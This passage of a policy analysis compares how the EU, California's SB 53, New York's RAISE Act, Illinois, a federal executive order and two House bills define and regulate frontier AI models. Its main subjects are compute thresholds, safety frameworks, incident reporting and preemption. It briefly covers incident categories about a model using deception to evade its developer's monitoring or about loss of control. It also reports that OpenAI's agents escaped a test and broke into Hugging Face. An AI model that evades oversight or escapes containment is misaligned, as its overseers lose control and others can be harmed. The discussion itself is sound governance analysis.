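5,000,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is below the European threshold. At 60 per cent it is about 1.07 × 10^25, which is above it. The two estimates differ by less than the 30 per cent error that the Commission accepts. A technical standard could require developers to calculate utilisation from logs of the whole training run, so that two honest engineers would get nearly the same answer.

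Whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data depends on which developers the law is meant to reach. The legislature or the regulator should therefore decide it, even though it looks like a detail of the calculation.

The same distinction applies to evaluations. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing each hacking task in a test on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. It will score about 20 per cent with one attempt per task, and about 89 per cent if it gets ten attempts and needs to succeed only once (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). When developers use the test to decide on safeguards, a committee is well placed to choose the number of attempts, the tools and how to report the result. But if a statute covered every model that scored above 50 per cent, the choice between one attempt and ten would decide who had legal duties, and the regulator would have to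 approve that choice.

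## California's SB 53 and the laws of New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with its own safety framework. European product laws, by contrast, let companies follow a standard written by a committee. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), names no technical standards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that closely follow SB 53.

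### Two tests and two sets of duties

SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. The law does not mention the computation used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission counts.

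A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model intending to use that much computation. The company must use or intend to use the computation itself, so one that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with little computation does not seem to qualify. SB 1047 and the EU's guidelines both set a point at which such a company becomes responsible for the result, but SB 53 does not.

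The second test is the developer's size. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Revenue from any business counts, so an AI start-up owned by a supermarket chain could qualify because of the chain's grocery sales.

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
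| Safety framework | no duty | write, publish and comply with one, and review it every year |
| Report when releasing a model | contact details, languages, intended uses, restrictions | summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Internal use of models | no duty | send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | no additional duty |
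| Public statements | nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | nor about compliance with the framework |
| Employees | no retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers | an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | none | up to $1 million per violation |

As the last row shows, the revenue test affects whether the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty under SB 53. A smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would break the law but could not face such a penalty. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue.

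The duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Thousands of separate scams that together cost victims $2 billion would probably not count, because they are not a single incident.

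### From the California Report to the final text

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He then commissioned the California Report on Frontier AI Policy from a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the data scientist Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, quotes the report's advice that no single threshold would suit every policy and that policymakers needed a way to change the metrics as well as the threshold values.

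SB 53 at first let the Attorney General update the definitions by regulation. The amendments of September 2025 removed this power and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The committee described these changes as a response to opponents' concerns.

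Under the final text, California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes. It must report every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It can recommend a different kind of test, including one based on capabilities, but the legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt it. A law passed in the autumn of 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, a year after the recommendation.

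The department also has to consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition applies to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute thresholds meet these criteria better than capability tests do, so the department could more easily justify a new compute figure than a new kind of threshold. It must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53.

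The advantage of this slow procedure is that elected legislators decide who has legal duties, so a developer cannot argue that an agency exceeded its powers by redefining a term. But the threshold is harder to update than in the EU, where the Commission can change it without a new statute.

### Regulating developers or models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses of AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives reasons for this approach. The frontier moves so fast that any threshold for models soon becomes outdated, but the companies that build the models change more slowly. A law that applies to a company can also cover its research practices, its security and all its models, including those it uses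 only internally.

GPT-5 shows the advantage of basing a law on the company. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 with less than 10^26 operations. If so, a law like SB 53 would not require OpenAI to publish a transparency report for GPT-5 or apply its framework to it, even if an earlier model had already made OpenAI a large frontier developer. A company-based law would cover GPT-5 regardless of its training compute.

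SB 53 is therefore only partly a developer-based law. It covers a company that trains a large model, but most of the company's duties apply only to models above the threshold. The whistleblower rules are broader, because an employee responsible for safety at a frontier developer can report a catastrophic risk from any of its foundation models, even a small one.

The main objection to a test based on company size is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Suppose a start-up has raised 2 billion dollars from investors but has nothing to sell yet. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations that is as good at finding software vulnerabilities as any in the world. If the start-up releases the model, SB 53 requires it to publish the model's languages and intended uses, but not to explain how it assessed the risk of cyberattacks. If it keeps the model for its own research instead, it doesn't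 have to publish anything.

Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce made this objection while the bill was pending and cited DeepSeek as an example. They could also quote the California Report, which warned against ordinary measures of company size. DeepSeek is not the best example, though. It became known for training capable models with unusually little compute, so the 10^26 threshold might well exclude its models even if California abolished the revenue test.

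The report's other concern, about large companies that were only trying out AI, matters less here because a company must meet both of SB 53's tests. The legislature acknowledged the remaining gap, finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and may need additional legislation.

The case for exempting small companies is weaker in frontier AI laws than in most others, because a company that can pay for 10^26 operations can probably also afford to write a safety framework, whatever its revenue. Adding an alternative test based on research spending, as in Anthropic's 2026 proposal, would cover the start-up in the example and still spare universities and small businesses.

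### Making companies keep their own promises

A framework under SB 53 must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. The first is how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Others include its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased models against theft. The law does not set the capability thresholds or specify which standard a developer should follow.

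Developers could comply with the first requirement by describing very different approaches to standards. One might write that it considers NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and relevant ISO standards where appropriate. This promises almost nothing that the Attorney General could prove the developer failed to do. Another might promise to keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate current and to have outside biologists test every frontier model for two weeks before release. That developer could face a penalty if it let the certificate lapse or released a model after three days of testing.

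The Attorney General would have to prove only that the company had not followed its framework, not that the model was dangerous or had harmed anyone. This is the main way SB 53 gives voluntary standards legal force. A standard binds a developer to the extent that the developer has written it into its framework.

Real frameworks differ in the same way. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for biological weapons would be harder to enforce than Anthropic's, because DeepMind would first have to estimate the expected harm and could defend a wide range of estimates.

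SB 53 also lets developers change their frameworks, and gives them 30 days to publish any materially modified version and its justification. Suppose a model reaches a threshold on 28 February and the company weakens the relevant safeguard on 1 March. It could release the model on 5 March and not publish the new framework until 31 March. It would have to summarise its risk assessments at release, which might alert outsiders to the change, and the Attorney General could argue that the published version still applied. But if the company published the new framework before releasing the model, it would probably not be violating this part of the law.

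SB 53 can stop a company from weakening its framework without explanation, as DeepMind did in 2025, but not from weakening it and publishing its reasons. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it feared that developers would otherwise face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. Five months after Newsom signed the law, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development and published its reasons. If the policy containing that pledge served as Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the law required only that the company explain the change publicly.

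A developer can also keep the framework the law requires modest and make more ambitious promises in a separate document, which the penalty for breaking a framework would not cover. The ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. That exemption would probably cover a promise the developer meant to keep and later abandoned.

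Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This criticism is largely right, although the summaries on internal use give the state some information the public does not have.

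SB 53 may make whistleblowers more useful. Bommasani and colleagues noted that an employee who reports a company for breaking its own safety policy may have no legal protection, because the company may not have broken any law. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own safety framework violates the law, so the report qualifies for protection. But only employees responsible for critical safety risks get this protection, and the September amendments removed contractors, so an outside tester who discovers that the company has ignored a result is not covered.

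The penalty is also small. One million dollars is 0.005 per cent of the annual revenue of a company that takes in 20 billion dollars, whereas the maximum fine under the EU AI Act would be 3 per cent. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a public finding that a company had broken its safety promises might drive away customers. But a company would still have little financial reason to delay an important model by even a day.

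### Incident reports and federal substitutes

California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

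If a foreign government stole the parameters of a frontier model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category. The EU's Code of Practice calls for such a theft to be reported within five days. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the escape would have counted as a loss-of-control incident only if someone had been injured. The fourth category might have applied if the agents had deceived OpenAI, but lawyers could argue about whether catastrophic risk had increased. The definition was deliberately narrow, and the Assembly committee lists it among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

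SB 53 also lets certain federal rules replace state incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is meant to address catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document complies with the state's reporting rules as long as it does so, even if the document requires reports only to the federal government. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law.

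The words "guidance document" allow a voluntary text to become binding. For example, NIST's office CAISI could publish voluntary guidance recommending that developers report serious incidents within ten days. If California designated that guidance and a large developer chose to follow it instead of the state rules, reporting an incident on the twelfth day could lead to a state penalty, even though California's own deadline is fifteen days.

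This gives developers one reporting procedure while California keeps its power to enforce. The office must withdraw a designation if the federal text no longer meets the conditions, so a weaker federal text would not weaken the state's rules for long. The substitution applies only to incident reporting, so a developer would still need a framework and transparency reports.

### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

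New York's amended law uses nearly the same definitions as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to amend it. She wrote in her memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

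New York's original RAISE Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered distilled models if their own compute cost exceeded $5 million. A large developer was one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such training, according to Mondaq's *New York’s RAISE Act*. The amendments replaced these definitions with California's.

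| Example | Original act | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| start-up with $30 million in revenue trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations for $150 million | covered as a large developer | covered, but only by the lighter duties |
| company with $2 billion in revenue trains a similar model for $80 million | not covered | covered by all the duties |
| developer with over $100 million in past frontier training distils a model with 5 × 10^24 operations for $8 million | model covered | model not covered |

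The amended act does better in the second example, because it still covers large models as computation gets cheaper. The original does better in the third, because it dealt with distillation directly.

The amendments also reduced the maximum penalties. The bill the legislature first passed allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended text, sets the limits at $1 million and $3 million. According to MultiState, the final act has no audit requirement or whistleblower protections.

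New York's version is stricter than California's in other ways. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten subjects, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" them. The vague passage on standards in the earlier example might satisfy California's law but not New York's. New York also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so.

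A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with it every two years, name their main owners and pay a share of its costs. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalty. The office will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so researchers and competitors can see which companies consider themselves covered. California's law does not provide for such a list.

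The New York office can also adopt rules and add reporting or publication requirements. It could, for example, require developers to send it their frameworks or publish information after an incident. But it can only recommend changes to the statute, so the legislature must make any change to the definition of a frontier model, as in California.

New York has copied California's clause on federal substitutes, but it also requires a developer that follows a designated federal rule to send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to the federal authorities. The ten-day federal guidance in the earlier example could probably replace California's rule but not New York's, because ten days is much longer than the 72 hours New York allows.

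### Illinois and a common state standard

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. The law requires a framework covering risk assessments, safeguards, cybersecurity, outside evaluation and internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Like California's law, it encourages but does not require developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies annual independent audits as the notable addition to what the earlier California and New York laws require.

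| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | office in the Department of Financial Services | emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Whistleblower protections | yes | no | yes |
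| Independent audits | no | no | yes |

The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the Illinois reporting rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start dates. The law firm argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer their models across the country, including in those three states.

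This is convincing for the frameworks. A developer can write one document detailed enough for New York and use it everywhere, and because the laws share a definition, it has to classify each model only once. It is less convincing for incidents, because a developer will have to report to several agencies and will probably adopt the 72-hour deadline for all of them. Each lawsuit over a framework would also fall under a single state's law, and courts in different states could interpret the same words differently.

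The three states may also find it hard to keep their definitions identical. If California's legislature lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^25 after a recommendation from its Department of Technology, a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations would be a frontier model in California, but not in New York or Illinois unless their legislatures passed their own amendments. Developers would probably still apply one framework to all their models, since the stricter state would require it, but researchers and auditors would no longer get the same list of models from all three laws.

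Other states may follow. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Early assessments of the state laws

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, October 2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), with Scott Singer as lead writer, broadly agrees. It treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while legislators are still unsure which rules would work. Companies design and disclose their own risk management, and public bodies check their claims.

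Verification is the least developed part of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* says that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It says three early decisions will shape how the law works: which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. Officials currently have limited control over the first two, because the legislature decides which companies are covered and SB 53 gives no agency express power to approve a framework or prescribe its level of detail.

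Some of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify* have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. Cuéllar, who also helped lead the California Report, now works at Anthropic, and another of the paper's writers has joined the California Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, who argued for developer-based regulation in 2025, was on the paper's advisory group and now works at OpenAI. These moves show that few people have worked on these laws and that many of them move between government, research and the companies, although this does not make the findings wrong.

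Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that transparency is not enough, even as a start. It says that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The latter is true of SB 53. A large developer could publish a weak framework, follow it exactly and release a dangerous model without violating the law's framework requirements. The published framework would still give legislators evidence for a stricter rule, and might help injured people show in court what the company had known.

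## The federal United States: a classified threshold for a voluntary review

The federal government has its own category of frontier model, but its threshold is classified, unlike the public thresholds in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. President Trump created the category on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A "covered frontier model" is one whose skill at tasks such as hacking reaches a level set by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of War.

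### How the order works

The order gave officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for both.

The NSA director decides which models count, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and defence officials. NIST had a say in designing the scheme but is not on this list. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this leaves the decision with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that the order does not explain how the NSA will define the category.

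A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners and sets no minimum period between that release and the public one. If a developer plans to give its model to selected security companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have access from 1 September, two months before the public. Breaking Defense instead describes the 30 days as coming before publication.

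The order also uses the category for defense. The ability to find software flaws that concerns the NSA could also help a hospital find flaws in its own software. The order tells CISA to help federal agencies, state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

Designation creates no legal duty for the developer. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The NSA can test a model that is already on the market and designate it without the developer's consent, and in that sense Breaking Defense is right that there is no opting out of the agency's oversight. But the order gives the NSA no power to demand an unreleased model.

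Like other capability tests, the NSA's test could cover a model trained efficiently enough to fall below the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. But it measures only cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that gave expert help with biological weapons but was poor at hacking, although President Biden's 2023 order addressed both dangers.

### The August framework and CAISI's agreements

On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to settle how the review would work, Nolan (2026) reported two days later in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The government did not publish the resulting framework.

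OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review. The submission alone does not show that Astra is a covered frontier model, because a developer may approach the government just to find out whether its model is covered.

Some companies had agreed to government testing before the order. In 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety research, testing and evaluation, according to Wccftech's *Sovereign AI Plays Officially Arrive*. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that in May 2026 the three companies agreed to share early versions of their models before public release, with CAISI leading the evaluations.

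Agreements with individual companies can work without a general definition of a frontier model, because the company and the agency can settle which model to test. The government needs a definition when it wants to treat all developers alike, including those it has never dealt with. A secret definition causes the most trouble in this second case.

### Whether the threshold has to be secret

The government justifies the secrecy on national security grounds. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the purpose of the order as giving the government an "early look" at powerful models, so that it knows more about potential security risks. Secrecy is easiest to justify for the test questions. If the NSA published them, developers might train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would become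 much less informative. Foreign hackers could also learn what the agency knows from questions based on real software flaws.

Keeping the whole framework secret is harder to justify. On 9 September, 28 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote to President Trump asking him to publish it. They ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and could entrench the largest companies' models. They also argued that Congress needed to see the framework before writing a law on the same subject.

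Critics also point to export controls, where the government published its thresholds even when it kept its assessment methods secret, so an exporter could find out whether it needed a licence. The supercomputer controls of the 1990s did have a public threshold, but manufacturers could also calculate a computer's speed themselves. If the NSA announced a threshold score of 50 per cent, that would not help a developer that could not take the test.

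The NSA could solve this by publishing a sample of the test. Suppose it has 200 hacking tasks and covers any model that completes more than half of them. It chooses 50 at random to publish, and a developer that has not trained on them finds that its model completes 15, or 30 per cent. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.13,

so the model would probably score between 17 and 43 per cent on tasks of this kind and is very likely below the threshold. A developer whose model completed 23 of the 50 could not be sure and would have to ask the government. Most developers would be far enough from the threshold to get a clear answer, and 150 tasks would stay secret. The published tasks would eventually leak into training data, so the NSA would have to replace them regularly.

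Under the present scheme, a developer outside the talks can still ask the government whether its model is covered, but it has to discuss an unreleased product with officials from an intelligence agency. This is harder for a start-up without security-cleared staff than for Google, and harder still for an open-source project with contributors in several countries. The answer applies only to that model, so the developer learns little about whether its next one will be covered.

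As long as the scheme is voluntary, a developer that wrongly believes its model is below the threshold breaks no law. The bigger problem with secrecy is that outsiders cannot check whether the scheme works. Researchers could score companies on their 2023 commitments to the White House because the text was public. Without a published definition or a list of covered models, they cannot score companies on this scheme, or tell whether a company that released a model without review had declined to take part or had a model below the threshold.

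If Congress made the review compulsory, it would probably have to make the threshold public. American courts can refuse to enforce a penalty when the law did not give fair notice of what it required, and a developer could hardly have notice of a classified score.

### Whether the review is licensing in practice

Unlike a licensing law, Executive Order 14409 does not forbid a company to release a product without permission or punish it for doing so. Some critics still regard the scheme as licensing under another name, and the subtitle of Ropes & Gray's analysis refers to its "mandatory implications".

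But the order leaves the government's other powers intact, including export controls. In June 2026, an export-control order took Anthropic's models offline. Export restrictions can have this effect even though they concern foreigners, because a model used over the internet normally has users abroad.

This episode is evidence that the government can stop a model without using the voluntary review. It is weaker evidence that the review itself is a licence, because Executive Order 14409 does not mention export controls or penalise companies that refuse to take part. But a company deciding whether to hand over its next model has to consider that the same government could take that model off the market, which is a good reason to cooperate even if no official makes a threat.

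Cooperating with the review doesn't protect a company from later restrictions. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so officials could review a model for 30 days, raise no objection and restrict it the following week. A licence would at least give the company a decision it could rely on or challenge in court. The critics' claim would be much stronger if the government used export controls against a company because it had refused the review.

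### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

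The accord seems to apply to the companies that signed it and not to a defined class of models. A developer that has not signed is outside the accord, however capable its models are. Press reports mention no compute threshold or capability test, and Nvidia's signature also fits this reading, because the company is best known for making chips. The lack of a definition may not matter much for internal controls, since a board committee can oversee everything a company does. It matters more for the auditor, who has to know which models to examine. Unless the accord settles this elsewhere, each company can decide which models those are, as under the Seoul commitments.

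### How two federal bills define a frontier model

Two bills from the House of Representatives would bring back a public compute threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released *The Great American AI Act* (2026) as a discussion draft on 4 June. In July they introduced a narrower bill based on it, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as H.R. 9925.

Both closely follow the states' definition of a frontier model, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act as drafted gives the figure as "10×26", which is 260. This is an awkward mistake because the figure determines which models the law covers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives it correctly, and a court would probably correct such an obvious slip.

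The bills differ more in how they classify developers. The Great American AI Act draft uses revenue in the preceding calendar year. A developer with $50 million or less has no duties as a frontier developer, and one with more than $500 million is a large frontier developer, as in the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws set no minimum revenue for ordinary frontier developers.

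The FRONTIER Act covers every developer of a frontier model. A developer counts as large if it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It counts as very large if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period.

The table applies these tests to four invented companies, each of which has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.

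| Company | California's SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| start-up with no revenue that has spent $2 billion on AI | frontier developer | not covered | frontier developer |
| start-up with revenue of $40 million last year and $70 million over three years; $3 billion spent on AI | frontier developer | not covered | large |
| retailer with revenue of $600 million a year; $400 million spent on AI over three years | large | large | frontier developer |
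| company with revenue of $20 billion a year; $30 billion spent on AI over three years | large | large | very large |

The FRONTIER Act's tests follow AI activity more closely. The second start-up, which has little revenue but spends heavily on AI, would have to publish a safety framework, and the retailer would not. The bill still has a gap, because a developer with no revenue, like the first start-up, cannot count as large no matter how much it spends. If developers had to meet only one of the tests instead of both, the first start-up would count as large too.

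The bills also define the relevant harms differently. The FRONTIER Act, like the state laws, counts only harm from a single incident. The Great American AI Act draft has no such limit, so it could cover thousands of small frauds that together cost more than a billion dollars.

Both bills would require developers to report the theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. Unlike California's narrower rule, either bill could therefore have required OpenAI to report its agents' escape as a loss of control.

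### How the bills would keep the definition current

Under the Great American AI Act draft, the director of CAISI would recommend changes to the definitions every year from January 2028. The director would have to consider thresholds in international standards and whether developers could tell that the law applied to them. Congress would have to pass any change. The draft's duties on frontier developers would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. If the law passed at the end of 2026, the director would make only two sets of recommendations before the duties expired.

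The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years. A new threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The power to raise the compute threshold but not lower it doesn't fit the purpose the bill gives it. The Under Secretary is supposed to choose thresholds that cover the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. But more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, and the bill does not authorise a capability test either. Allowing only increases protects small developers from an agency that keeps widening its own authority, but Congress would have to act if small models became dangerous.

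Voluntary standards would matter more under the FRONTIER Act than under California's law. Among other things, a large developer would have to explain how its framework incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". The Under Secretary would also set binding minimum requirements for frameworks, and could include parts of a voluntary standard in them. A developer could therefore not comply with a framework that promised almost nothing, although it might be able to in California.

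### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order of up to 45 days, and then a final order of 90 days, which could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the provisional order, and could challenge a final order in court. Violating either order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day.

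This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the government tried to use export controls for that reason, the developer could sue. The government could still use them for another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army, and the two reasons would often be hard to tell apart.

The compute threshold would therefore also determine which developers got this protection. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations that is very good at hacking. The NSA could designate it a covered frontier model, but it would not be a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary could not normally issue an emergency order against it, and its developer could not use the act to challenge restrictions under other laws.

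Under the bill, an order against a frontier model also covers modified versions of it and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. A developer could not avoid the order by distilling the model into a smaller one. This is a sensible way to deal with distillation because coverage depends on where a model's abilities came from, not on how much compute the last stage of training took.

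### What would happen to state laws

Preemption, by which federal law overrides state law, is the most disputed part of both bills. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Great American AI Act draft is narrower. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but they could still regulate what happens once a model is released.

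The draft would probably override much of the California, New York and Illinois laws, because it counts assessing a model's safety before release as development. But those laws also contain duties that apply at or after release. A developer could argue that California's transparency reports are about development, while the state could answer that they are due only when a model is released. Requirements to report incidents involving released models would be more likely to remain in force.

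The FRONTIER Act would bar states, with no end date, from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors evidently intend the ban to cover existing laws, because their summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill's text supports this reading, since it forbids states to "enforce" such rules as well as adopt them. However, the word "new" could be read as sparing existing laws. Congress could avoid a lawsuit over this by deleting "new" or naming the three laws in the bill.

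State whistleblower protections would probably remain in force, since whistleblowing is not one of the three subjects. That matters because the FRONTIER Act, unlike the earlier draft, has no whistleblower rules of its own.

The federal definition could also leave states free to regulate smaller models. The bans on state rules about transparency and auditing concern "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk from a frontier model. On a literal reading, California could not require a safety framework for a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations but could require one for a model trained with 5 × 10^25. If the Under Secretary later raised the federal threshold to 10^27, California could require one for the larger model too. A court might reject this reading because the sponsors wanted a uniform national standard. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office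 of Rep. Jay Obernolte, sets out that goal. The ban on state incident reporting doesn't leave this gap because it covers AI models of any size.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers expected the draft to fail because of opposition from industry and members of Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation describes the FRONTIER Act as the draft's successor and notes that the draft's preemption drew criticism. The new bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan listed no further action by early September. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

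### A definition maintained by CAISI

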